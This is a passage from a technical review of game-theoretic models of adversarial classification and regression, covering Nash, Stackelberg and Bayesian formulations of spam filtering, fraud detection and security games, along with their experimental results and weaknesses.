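The 2012 study used four collections of email in chronological order: 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from mailing lists supplemented with spam, 108,178 of the researchers' own messages, and 75,496 from a public spam-filtering benchmark, TREC 2007. Brückner and colleagues trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection. They scored the filters by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

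In one experiment, they simulated an attacker who plays its equilibrium move, and compared Nash logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression.

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, no attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
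| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does better under attack than a filter that ignores attackers in all four collections, but worse when nobody attacks. On the email provider's messages, it scores 0.013 higher under attack and 0.033 lower without one, so the provider needs a fairly good reason to expect this attack before the Nash filter is worth using. As in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the simulated attacker has exactly the costs that the defender assumes.

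A more realistic test used later email from real senders. Brückner and colleagues divided each collection's later messages into 20 consecutive periods and counted the periods in which one filter was significantly better than another. Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 of the 80 periods and lost in 5. Against a support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, it won 57 and lost 8. The benefit was small on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, and it shrank when the filters had more training data. Training could take up to 150 times as long.

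The Nash filter also beat a worst-case filter by 57 to 5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate objectives, because the worst-case filter assumes an attacker who can only delete words, up to 25 per spam message, while the attacker in the Nash model can also add words.

An experiment in the 2009 paper tests the difference in objectives more directly. Brückner and Scheffer supposed that the provider deletes the spam it detects and pays to store everything else, so missing a large spam message costs it more than missing a small one. The spammer cares equally about every spam message. For almost any given share of legitimate mail delivered, the Nash filter needed less storage than the others. It had no such advantage over a minimax solution when the two players had exactly opposite losses. Accounting for storage costs also improved the ordinary filters, so it explains some of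 the benefit, but the Nash filter still did better than they did.

The minimax solution can do so well with opposite losses because, when the players move simultaneously, neither player's regulariser affects the other's best choice. So although the game isn't zero-sum, Brückner and Scheffer can combine its two cost functions into one and find the equilibrium, if it is unique, by solving a zero-sum game.

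### Can the defender estimate the attacker's costs?

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate *ρ*_A from email. They trained filters on the 2,000 oldest messages and tested them on the next 2,000, hoping that the differences between the two batches would show how readily senders alter their messages. Changing *ρ*_A had almost no effect on performance on the second batch, but it did affect performance on later mail. They concluded that *ρ*_A is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future mail or other knowledge about the attacker. For the remaining experiments with Nash logistic regression, they fixed *ρ*_A at 8, which had generally worked well on the second batch.

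The defender could estimate its own parameter *ρ*_D this way, but that is a much smaller achievement. The good results on later email show that a rough value of *ρ*_A can be useful, but like Liu and Chawla's tests, they don't measure real spammers' costs.

The choice of *ρ*_A strongly affects which attacks the defender prepares for. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) counts the words that the attacker changes in its version of the game, where the defender moves first.

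| *ρ*_A | Words added per spam message | Words deleted per spam message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Legitimate messages hardly change, because a filter that works reasonably well already lets them through. Even at *ρ*_A = 4, the model adds or deletes about 3 words in each.

### The defender moves first

A spammer who can send test messages knows something about the filter before it chooses a disguise. In the 2011 model, the defender therefore commits to its weights and the attacker responds after seeing them. Let *θ*_D and *θ*_A be the two cost functions. For any weights *w*, the attacker's best responses are

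*S*(*w*) = the sets of altered messages *X*′ that minimise *θ*_A(*w*, *X*′),

and the defender solves

min over *w* of [max over *X*′ in *S*(*w*) of *θ*_D(*w*, *X*′)].

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because the defender's problem contains the attacker's. The maximum means that if several replies are equally good for the attacker, the defender plans for the one that hurts the defender most.

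As in the spam example with commitment, the defender has to know the attacker's costs and options, while the attacker needs to know only the deployed filter and its own costs. The attacker doesn't have to work out an equilibrium, and it doesn't matter if the game has several Nash equilibria. But the defender still relies on the attacker to minimise the costs the defender attributed to it.

Two-level problems are hard to solve even when every function is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify theirs by using squared distance as the penalty for changing a message. If the attacker's loss is convex and the attacker can move messages freely in feature space, its best response is to move each message along the weight vector by an amount the defender can calculate.

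This is easiest to see with a linear loss, where the attacker's loss is proportional to the score. If all messages count equally, the attacker's best response lowers every score by ‖*w*‖²/*ρ*_A. Suppose ‖*w*‖² is 4 and the defender believes that *ρ*_A is 8. The defender then expects scores to fall by 0.5, so a spam message that originally scored 0.8 should arrive at 0.3 and be blocked. If *ρ*_A is really 4, the score falls by 1, to −0.2, and the message gets through. As in the spam example, the overall scale of the attacker's objective doesn't matter, only how the attacker weighs a lower score against the penalty for changing a message.

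In tests on the same four collections, the defender-first filter with logistic loss beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 periods and lost in 5. Against Nash logistic regression it won 16 and lost 14, so these data don't show that the order of moves matters. Against a defender-first filter that assumed the worst case it won 48 and lost 9, so at least in this comparison, the attacker's assumed objective mattered more than the order of moves.

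### When the defender is wrong about *s*

In the spam example, the attacker's payoff from switching to text messages, *s*, corresponds to *ρ*_A. A defender who believes *s* is 1 commits to running the Strict filter with probability *p* = 1/2. Disguised spam then earns the attacker 1 on average.

| Real *s* | Attacker's reply to *p* = 1/2 | Defender's payoff | Payoff if it had known *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
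| 0.8 | Disguise | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| 1 | Switch | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.2 | Switch | −1.5 | −1.2 |

If *s* is 0.8, the defender gets less than −2, the Nash equilibrium payoff it could have had without knowing *s*. If *s* is 1.2, the defender loses only 0.3 by being stricter than necessary.

As with the earlier wrong guesses, overestimating *s* is worse than underestimating it, and even a tiny overestimate keeps the attacker in email.

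A defender who knows only that *s* is at least 0.8 can choose *p* = 0.6, which guarantees a payoff of −1.8 with the usual treatment of ties, still better than the Nash payoff. If *s* might be below 2/3, no such guarantee is possible, because the filter would have to be so strict that the defender would lose more by driving the attacker away than by tolerating the spam. A defender who can assign probabilities to the values of *s*, as the later models with priors assume, can do better than by planning for the lowest one.

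### Equally good replies

A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs exactly may still be unable to predict the attacker's reply. The tie at *p* = 1/2 is a minor problem, since a slightly stricter filter breaks it.

Changing *p* does not break every tie. Suppose that an attacker who leaves email can either send text messages or make fraudulent calls to the defender's support line. Each option earns the attacker 1 under either filter, so no value of *p* makes it prefer one to the other, but the calls lower the defender's payoff by 1. If the defender sets *p* just above one half, the attacker leaves email, and the defender gets about −1.5 if the attacker chooses text messages and −2.5 if it chooses calls.

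An optimistic defender assumes that the attacker will choose text messages, and commits. A pessimistic one assumes calls and runs the Light filter, for a payoff of −2. The defender can't tell from the attacker's payoffs which assumption is right. Pessimism makes more sense if the attacker bears a grudge, but a spammer who only wants money has no reason to prefer calls to text messages.

The 2011 model uses the pessimistic assumption, but its other assumptions make the choice irrelevant. Since the model penalizes changes by squared distance, the attacker has only one best position in feature space for each message. Several emails may share that position, but the filter gives them all the same score.

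Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop these assumptions. Their attacker controls a random generator of messages, and they prove that the generator can have several best settings, so the attacker's best reply needn't be unique. However, the two settings in their proof generate exactly the same message, so that tie makes no difference to the defender, and the proof doesn't give an example in which pessimism would change the filter. They report better results than the 2011 model on spam and fake reviews.

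### How much freedom to give the attacker

A pessimistic defender can also go wrong by preparing for replies that no real attacker would choose. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, using a fraudulent email that tells the reader their account "has been compromised". They use BERT, a language model from Google, to represent each email as a list of 128 numbers. They measure how similar two emails are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

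Rewording the email to say that the account "is in danger" gets it past the filter, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters has a similarity of only 0.735, but it gives the attacker a lower loss, 0.443 compared with 0.869. An attacker who cared only about the filter would therefore send the random letters, which wouldn't defraud anyone. Benfield and colleagues limit the attacker in their model to messages with a similarity of at least *δ* to the original.

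The defender now has to know *δ*. It could estimate *δ* from pairs of original and disguised messages, but a provider rarely has the earlier versions of a spam email. Benfield and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Comparing the values requires data, and the 2012 study had already found that past email gives little information about the attacker's costs.

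*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) extends the approach to regression, where the defender predicts a number instead of a class. In its example, a surveyor uses a model to value houses, and an owner whose house is 4 km from a station may claim that it is closer. If the game set no limit on the lie, the owner would claim to live next to the station, and the surveyor would easily spot that this was false.

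They tested the method on quality scores for 4,898 bottles of wine and prices for 414 houses. Simulated attackers, each with its own similarity limit between 0.8 and 1, altered some of the test records to raise the prediction by two standard deviations. The method had its lowest average squared error with *δ* = 0.95 and only one training record under the attacker's control for wine and two for houses. At these settings it did better than both ordinary linear regression and an adapted version of the 2011 model. With more records under the attacker's control, the error generally rose again and levelled off at about that of ordinary regression, although the housing data also gave good results with 13 to 23 records. Overestimating the attacker could therefore remove the method's advantage over ordinary regression.

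These results are hard to interpret as evidence for pessimism. The attacker, who owns the house, has many equally good replies because many lies produce the target valuation. But the defender's error on a house depends only on the valuation and the true price, so these lies are all equally bad for the defender, and an optimistic defender would choose the same weights as a pessimistic one.

The limit is also weak because it restricts only the direction of a record. Doubling every number in a record keeps the similarity at 1 but doubles a linear prediction that has no constant term. If the original prediction is positive, an attacker can reach any higher target by scaling up the record, without coming near the limit. The differences that Benfield and colleagues report between values of *δ* may therefore be partly due to their algorithm, which searches for points that satisfy certain necessary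 conditions and may not find the true optimum.

Their simulated attackers also respond to an initial set of weights, but in the model the attacker sees the weights that the defender finally deploys. An owner who had studied the surveyor's new model might tell a different lie.

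## From 2013: the defender has beliefs about the attacker's payoffs instead of knowledge

Suppose the defender in the spam example doesn't know *s*, the attacker's payoff from switching to text messages, but has dealt with two kinds of spammer. With probability *q*, *s* is 0.8, and otherwise it is 1.2. As before, the defender commits to running the Strict filter with probability *p*, and the attacker sees *p* before choosing.

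If *p* is 0.6, both kinds of attacker leave email and the defender gets −1.8. If *p* is 0.4, only the attacker with *s* = 1.2 leaves. The defender then gets −1.2 against that attacker and −2.4 against the other, which averages

−1.2(1 − *q*) − 2.4*q* = −1.2 − 1.2*q*.

The two choices are equally good at *q* = 1/2. Below that the defender should choose 0.4, and above it 0.6.

Optimizing against the average attacker is a mistake. If *q* is 1/2, the average value of *s* is 1, and *p* = 1/2 would be the best commitment against an attacker with that value. But neither kind of attacker here has that value. At *p* = 1/2, one kind disguises its spam and leaves the defender with −2.5, while the other switches and leaves it with −1.5. The defender's average payoff is −2, which is no better than running the Light filter all the time.

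The defender only needs to know whether *q* is above one half. If it gets this wrong and chooses 0.4 when *q* is above 2/3, it does worse than −2 and would have been better off not trying to drive anyone away. If it makes the opposite mistake, it is still guaranteed −1.8. Being able to tell the two kinds of attacker apart helps most at *q* = 1/2, where it raises the defender's average from −1.8 to −1.5.

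The best commitment depends on the shape of the prior as well as its average. If *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the best commitment is *p* = 0.6, the same as a defender who planned for the lowest value would choose.

This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits while knowing only how likely each type of follower is. With one type of follower, Conitzer's method finds the best commitment by solving one small problem for each possible reply. With several types, it must solve one for each combination of replies, and ten types with five replies each have 9,765,625 combinations. In the spam example, most combinations can be ignored because an attacker with a higher *s* always leaves email before one with a lower *s*, but the general problem is NP-hard.

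### Regression against an attacker with a target

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) brought priors into adversarial learning with a game about regression. For example, a tax office might value houses from details that the owners report, and an owner might understate the floor area to pay less tax.

In the version with quadratic costs, the defender chooses weights *w*, and the attacker changes each record *x*ᵢ into *x*′ᵢ. The true value is *y*ᵢ and the attacker wants the prediction to be *z*ᵢ. Their costs are:

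- **Defender:** Σ *d*ᵢ(*w*·*x*′ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² + ‖*w*‖²
- **Attacker:** Σ *γ*ᵢ(*w*·*x*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² + Σ ‖*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖²

The factor *γ*ᵢ sets how much the attacker cares about reaching its target compared with the cost of changing the record. The attacker knows these factors, but the defender has only a prior over them. The defender also knows the targets and the form of the attacker's costs, so it knows which low valuation an owner wants but not how badly the owner wants it.

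The attacker's strategy is now a rule that gives the altered records for every possible *γ*. In a Bayesian equilibrium, this rule minimises the attacker's cost for each *γ* given the defender's weights, and the weights minimise the defender's average cost over the prior given the rule.

The attacker's best response has a simple formula, which Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, take from the 2013 paper. It moves each record along the weight vector, and the prediction becomes

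(*w*·*x* + *γ*‖*w*‖²*z*) / (1 + *γ*‖*w*‖²).

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. If ‖*w*‖ is 1 and *γ* is 1, the attacker moves the prediction halfway to the target. If *γ* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the prediction either stays where it is or moves two thirds of the way, so on average it moves one third of the way. A defender who replaced the prior with its average would expect too much manipulation and miss that half the owners are honest.

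### When the Bayesian equilibrium is unique

Großhans and colleagues gave conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium when costs are quadratic. Guo and colleagues extended the result to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic losses common in spam filtering.

Their condition compares any two different pairs of strategies. It multiplies the change in the slope of each player's cost function between the two pairs by the change in that player's own move, then adds the two products and averages over the prior. If the total is always positive, the game has at most one equilibrium. If the players' moves also come from bounded, closed and convex sets, it has exactly one. Rosen's theorem, which Brückner and colleagues used for games without a prior, rests on the same idea.

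The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the tax office values one house from one feature. The honest value of the feature is 1, the house is worth 1, and the owner would like a valuation of 0. Let *γ* be 1 with certainty, and let the office's penalty be 0.1*w*². The total is negative for some pairs of moves near *w* = 1 and *x*′ = 1, but the game still has only one equilibrium, at *w* = 1.57.

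Guo and colleagues also wanted algorithms that provably find the equilibrium. If the prior allows for *K* types, the solution consists of one set of weights and, for each type, a set of altered records. With 54 features, 500 messages and ten types, that is 270,054 numbers. At each step, one of their algorithms updates the weights and one randomly chosen type's records, so a step takes no longer when there are more types. Under a stronger form of the condition, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps.

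### Does the prior improve predictions?

Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian equilibrium strategy with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, without minimax, on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. For each of ten random splits of the data, they trained each method on 500 messages and tested it on 500 others that a simulated attacker had altered. They drew the attacker's factors 500 times from the prior for each split, but computed the Nash strategy as if the factors equaled their average.

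The Nash strategy and ordinary regression did fairly well when the prior had little variance. When the variance was large, their errors grew and Guo and colleagues' method did better, as one would expect, since an average describes a prior less well the wider it is. But the simulated attacker's factors came from the defender's prior, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

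The comparison has another problem. Guo and colleagues define the equilibrium for players who move simultaneously, so the defender should take the attacker's rule as given. But for an attacker with quadratic costs, their method substitutes the attacker's best response into the defender's cost function and then minimises over *w*. The defender therefore accounts for how its weights will affect the attacker, as a Stackelberg leader does.

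The two solutions can differ widely. In the example with one house, the simultaneous equilibrium has a weight of 1.57, a valuation of 0.45 and a total cost to the office of 0.55. If the office commits first, the weight is 0.78, the valuation 0.48 and the total cost 0.33. In the simultaneous game, the office raises the weight to make up for understated features, which gives the owner more reason to understate them. An office that commits first anticipates this and keeps the weight low. Some of the improvement that Guo and colleagues report may therefore come from moving first, not from finding the Bayesian equilibrium more accurately.

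### Choosing among all possible classifiers

In these regression models, the form of the prediction is fixed in advance and the defender chooses only the weights. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, the defender can choose any rule that labels each possible message as an attack or as normal, or randomize among such rules.

In their model, both sides know all the payoffs. An attacker who sends *v* gets a reward *R*(*v*) and loses a fixed amount if the defender detects the attack. The attacker keeps the reward even if detected, just as the owner of a malicious app keeps the money it earned before the store removed it. The defender loses what the attacker gains, and false alarms add to the defender's losses.

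Dritsoula and colleagues found that the defender has to randomise, but can do so using only rules that set a threshold on the attacker's reward. Suppose detection reduces the attacker's payoff by 10, and the defender wants to limit that payoff to 2. An attack with a reward of 7 must then be detected with probability one half, since 7 − 10/2 = 2. A lower probability would give the attacker more than 2, and a higher one would only cause extra false alarms. The required probability depends only on a message's reward and rises with it, so the defender can draw a threshold at random and flag every message whose reward exceeds it.

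Here the attacker's payoff function determines the form of the classifier, so a defender who doesn't know that function doesn't know which kind of rule to use. In logistic regression, by contrast, the boundary between the two classes has a fixed form whatever the attacker wants.

### One number for each type of attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) models the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs as a Bayesian game. An attacker of type *i* gains *U*ᵢ(*v*) if its message *v* gets through and loses *L*ᵢ(*v*) if the defender detects it. The defender knows these functions for every type, and how common each type is, but can't tell which type it is facing.

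The defender can hold type *i* to a payoff of at most *G*ᵢ by detecting each message with a probability of at least

(*U*ᵢ(*v*) − *G*ᵢ) / (*U*ᵢ(*v*) + *L*ᵢ(*v*)).

To hold every type to its limit, the defender computes this number for each type and sets *π*(*v*) to the largest, or to zero if they are all negative. The defender then draws a random number *t* between 0 and 1 and flags *v* if *π*(*v*) is at least *t*.

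The defender now only has to choose the limits *G*ᵢ, one for each type of attacker. Lower limits reduce the damage from attacks but cause more false alarms, so the defender picks the limits that minimize the total loss from both. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible messages, and the number of possible classifiers is 2 to the power of the number of messages, but a defender facing two types of attacker only has to choose two numbers.

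This works because the attacker gains what the defender loses, apart from the defender's losses from false alarms. The attacker can't influence false alarms, so adding those losses to its payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's behaviour. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore also maximises the payoff it can guarantee itself. Roussillon and Loiseau note that the argument still holds if the attacker gains only a fixed fraction of what the defender loses. It wouldn't apply to the original spam example, where the defender loses more from a disguised message when the filter is Strict, although the attacker gains less.

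The defender also needs less information than the definition of the game suggests. If it has a sample of past messages with their true labels and attacker types, it can choose the limits that would have worked best on that sample, without separately estimating how common attacks are or what normal messages look like. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the chance of finding exactly optimal limits approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows, although the rate can be arbitrarily slow in some games. The defender must still know each attacker type's payoff function.

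### Flagging card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments that European customers made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They look only at each payment's amount, *A*. A fraudster gains *A* if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank stops it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank *ℓA*, where *ℓ* is a small fraction.

With these payoffs, the formula gives a probability of 1 − *G*/*A* for flagging a payment if *A* is above *G*, and zero for smaller payments. A fraudster can then expect at most *G*, however large the payment. For *ℓ* = 0.006, the method flags a payment of €700 about 90% of the time, so *G* must be roughly €70. For *ℓ* = 0.074, it flags the same payment only about 10% of the time, so *G* must be roughly €630.

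Raising *G* by one euro costs the bank an extra euro on each fraudulent payment and saves it *ℓ* euros on each honest payment above *G*. At the best *G*, the added cost equals the saving, so the share of honest payments above *G* equals the ratio of fraudulent to honest payments, divided by *ℓ*. That share is about 29% for *ℓ* = 0.006 and 2.3% for *ℓ* = 0.074.

No bank would block nine out of ten honest payments of €700, and Roussillon and Loiseau say that the example isn't a practical system. It ignores the other 28 anonymised features of each payment, which might help tell honest customers from fraudsters. It has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't test how the model handles uncertainty about payoffs. Roussillon and Loiseau also replaced the real frauds with simulated attackers who respond optimally to the bank's rule.

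### Learning which attackers are common

A new bank may have no past payments to learn from. Roussillon and Loiseau therefore also consider a defender who adjusts its limits after every message. After an honest message, the defender changes the limits in the direction that would have made a false alarm less costly. After an attack by type *i*, the defender lowers *G*ᵢ. These adjustments become smaller over time.

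They measure the result by regret, which is the defender's total loss minus the loss it would have had with the best fixed strategy, allowing for the attackers' responses to that strategy. After *T* messages, the regret is at most

*D*²√*T*/2 + (√*T* − 1/2)*L*².

Here *D* is the maximum distance between two strategies, and *L* limits how sharply the loss can change with the strategy. If the defender adjusted the detection probability of each possible message separately, *D*² would equal the number of possible messages. With 30 yes-or-no features and 10,000 messages, the bound would be over 50 billion, too large to be useful. Suppose instead that the defender adjusts only the limits for two types, and that payoffs are scaled so that each limit lies between 0 and 1 and *L* is 1. Then *D*² is 2 and the bound is about 200, or 0.02 per message.

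To learn how common each type of attacker is, the defender has to find out after each message whether it was an attack and which type sent it. A bank usually learns about a fraud when the customer complains, but it can't infer the fraudster's payoff function from the complaint. The method also assumes that the defender already knows each type's payoffs.

### Does the attacker have to know the prior?

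A Bayesian game usually assumes the prior is common knowledge. The defender may be unsure of the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker knows what probabilities the defender assigns to them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) doubt that common knowledge can be assumed in security, where adversaries try to hide information. For example, a spammer who hides its profits from a provider is unlikely to know what probabilities the provider assigns to them.

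This is a serious problem for the simultaneous regression game, because an owner has to predict the tax office's weights, which depend on the office's prior. If the office believes most owners are honest, but the owners think it believes most are dishonest, the two sides will prepare for different equilibria.

The objection matters less in the other models. The spammer who sees *p* needs to know only *p* and its own *s*, so the defender can use any prior without telling anyone. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender's strategy guarantees it a certain average payoff whatever the attackers know or do, provided the defender is right about the types' payoffs and frequencies. The attackers would need to know the prior to play their side of the equilibrium, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their doing so.

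### Simulating the attacker

If the players move simultaneously and their payoffs aren't opposites, the defender can still drop the common prior by not seeking an equilibrium. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event and estimates its probability by simulating the attacker's decision. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues applied this method to Dalvi and colleagues' model in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018).

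Dalvi and colleagues' defender adds up the probabilities of the originals that the attacker would turn into a message *x*′. Naveiro and colleagues' defender includes every original that could have led to *x*′, and multiplies its probability by the chance that the attacker would make that change:

*P*′(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* becomes *x*′) × *P*(*x* | spam).

If the defender has full knowledge of the attacker, every *P*(*x* becomes *x*′) is 0 or 1, and the formula is the same as Dalvi and colleagues'.

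The change fixes a weakness of the earlier filter. In the example with "syntax" and "seminar", the corrected filter passed an undisguised message, despite odds of 100 to 1 that it was spam, because the defender assumed that no spammer would send it. Suppose the defender allows a 10% chance that adding words is not worthwhile for this spammer. The odds then fall only to 10 to 1, which is still above the threshold of 5.5, so the filter blocks the message, as it would even if the chance were 6%.

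To estimate these chances, the defender chooses a probability distribution for each thing it doesn't know about the attacker: the gain from a message that gets through, the loss from one that doesn't, the cost of each change, the attacker's attitude to risk, and how likely the attacker thinks the filter is to block each version of the message. It then draws one value from each distribution, works out which change would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the simulated attacker adds "syntax" in 300 of the runs, the defender puts the probability of that change at 30%.

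### An experiment with one added word

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, using 54 words as features. They trained the filters on three quarters of the messages and let a simulated attacker add at most one word to each spam message in the remaining quarter. The figures are averages over 100 random splits. The figures for naive Bayes without an attack come from Rios Insua and colleagues.

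| Filter | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 19% | about 7% |
| Naive Bayes, attack | 76.1% | 50% | about 7% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, attack | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(Both papers print 0.680 as the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocks. That can't be right, because the accuracy would then be much lower. A share of 0.068 would fit.)

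The new filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did with no attack because, like Dalvi and colleagues' filter, it can let through legitimate mail that looks like unaltered spam. In a further test on the Ling-Spam collection, where the attacker could add two words, naive Bayes missed all the spam, while a faster version of the new filter missed 5.7% of it.

But this defender is only slightly uncertain about the attacker's payoffs. The attacker gains 5 from each message that gets through, and the defender's distribution for this gain has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding a word costs the attacker 0.5, and the defender thinks the cost is between 0.4 and 0.6. The table therefore shows how well the method works for a defender whose beliefs are nearly exact and centred on the truth.

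Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the defender is wrong about one of the attacker's beliefs. They varied the attacker's estimate of its chance of being blocked, and compared their filter with one that treats this estimate as known. When the estimate was close to what the defender assumed, the two filters did about equally well, unless the defender allowed for too much uncertainty, which made the new filter worse. When the estimate was far from what the defender assumed, the new filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the errors came from the kind of distribution the defender assumed, and above 87% when they came from another kind. These tests show that the method can work against an attacker with unexpected beliefs, but they don't include an attacker with unexpected gains or costs.

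The method also takes a lot of computation. To classify a message that contains ten of the 54 words, the filter has to consider eleven possible originals and simulate 1,000 decisions for each. If the attacker could add or remove any of the words, there would be 2⁵⁴ possible changes, or about 18 quadrillion. Naveiro and colleagues save time by sampling the originals. Sampling half of them reduces accuracy to 90.5%, and sampling a tenth reduces it to 84.1%, which is still better than naive Bayes under attack.

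### Beliefs about beliefs

The hardest distribution to choose is the one over what the attacker expects the filter to do. The spam example with simultaneous moves shows why. If the Strict filter costs the provider 1, the provider's best filter depends on how often the attacker disguises its spam. An attacker with *s* = 0.8 disguises its spam if it thinks the probability of a Strict filter is below 0.6. For an attacker with *s* = 1.2, the threshold is 0.4.

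A provider that doesn't know what the attacker expects might treat every value of the attacker's estimate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then expects the first kind of attacker to disguise with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If *q* is again the chance that *s* is 0.8, the Light filter gives the provider an average of −0.8 − 0.4*q*, and the Strict filter always gives it −1. The provider should run the Strict filter if *q* is above one half.

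If the provider instead believes that the attacker's estimate lies between 0 and 0.5, perhaps because most providers are lenient, it expects the first kind always to disguise and the second to do so 80% of the time. The Strict filter is then better whatever *q* is, so the provider's belief about the attacker's expectations can matter more than its belief about the attacker's payoffs.

The provider might try to work out what the attacker expects by simulating the attacker's analysis of the provider. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the provider has settled on the Strict filter. An attacker who reproduced the provider's calculation would expect the Strict filter and switch to text messages. A provider who foresaw that would run the Light filter, and an attacker who foresaw that would go back to disguising its spam. The answer changes at each further step, so the recommendation depends on where the provider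 stops.

An equilibrium avoids this problem because each side's expectations match what the other does. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't require this, so the simulated attacker may be responding to a filter that the defender never deploys. Naveiro and colleagues suggest continuing until the defender has no more information to use, then choosing a prior that favours no particular answer. In their experiment, they stop at the first step and assume that the attacker's estimate of its chance of being blocked is centred on the defender's estimate of the chance that the message is spam.

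That is a convenient starting point, but a spammer may have quite different ideas about the filter. Naveiro and colleagues propose extending the method to repeated play, so the defender can update its beliefs about the attacker's payoffs and expectations after seeing what the attacker does.

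## From 2014: learning the attacker's payoffs from its responses, and attackers who respond falsely

Naveiro and colleagues suggested that a defender could update its beliefs after seeing what the attacker does. A defender who moves first can also run experiments. In the spam example, it could try different values of *p*, the probability of the Strict filter, keeping each one for a week so that the spammer has time to learn it.

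Suppose *s*, the attacker's payoff from switching to text messages, is 0.9. The attacker then leaves email once *p* reaches 0.55. The defender doesn't know this and starts at 0.5, where the spam continues. It then tries 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the spam stops each time. After four weeks, it knows the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.5625. Committing to 0.5625 gives it a payoff of −1.69, compared with −1.65 if it had known *s*. Each further week of testing would halve the remaining range.

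Each of these weeks is a response query. The defender has only one threshold to find when there are two filters and two replies, but it has to map a larger space when either side has more moves.

### Mapping the replies

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gave a method for any finite number of moves. If the leader has three moves, its possible mixes form a triangle with one move at each corner. Each of the follower's replies is best in one region of the triangle, and straight lines separate the regions.

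In one of their examples, the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's move and 0 otherwise, so it plays whichever move the leader is most likely to make. This divides the triangle into three regions, one around each corner. The leader gets 4 if it plays its second move while the follower plays the first, and at most 1 otherwise. The leader does best by playing each of its first two moves half the time, which gives it 2 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. This mix lies on the line between two regions, so a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to find that line.

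The algorithm first tries random mixes until it has seen every reply that is best in a reasonably large region. It starts by assuming that each region could cover the whole triangle. As long as two of these assumed regions overlap, it queries a point in the overlap. The reply there must differ from at least one of the two regions' replies, so a boundary lies between the new point and an earlier point that produced a different reply. The algorithm finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment between those points, locates enough other points on the boundary to fix its position, and trims the assumed regions.

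If the leader has *d* moves and the follower has *k*, the number of queries grows no faster than

(1/*ε*)*k* log *k* + *dk*²*L*,

where *ε* is the share of the space that the smallest region occupies and *L* measures the precision needed to describe the solution. The first term comes from the random search. A region that takes up a thousandth of the space takes about a thousand tries to hit.

### Guards and targets

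*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) applied this idea to security games. In these games, the defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets. The attacker sees how likely each target is to have a guard and attacks the one with the highest expected payoff. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Los Angeles airport police have used algorithms based on such games. Blum and colleagues explain that these systems rely on experts and historical data to estimate the attackers' payoffs, and that bad estimates can be damaging.

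The earlier method treats every way of placing the guards as a separate move. If each of 20 guards has a separate pair of doors and can protect one of them, there are more than a million placements. But the attacker only cares about the probability that each door has a guard, so the defender can work with 40 probabilities instead. The probabilities that lead the attacker to choose a given target again form a convex region.

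The algorithm begins with very little protection anywhere and lists the target the attacker chooses. It then looks for the best way to protect the listed targets while leaving the others almost unguarded. If the attacker responds by choosing a new target, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats the search. Blum and colleagues prove that if the attacker instead chooses a target already on the list, the best commitment overall also leads to an attack on a listed target, so the algorithm can stop looking for new ones.

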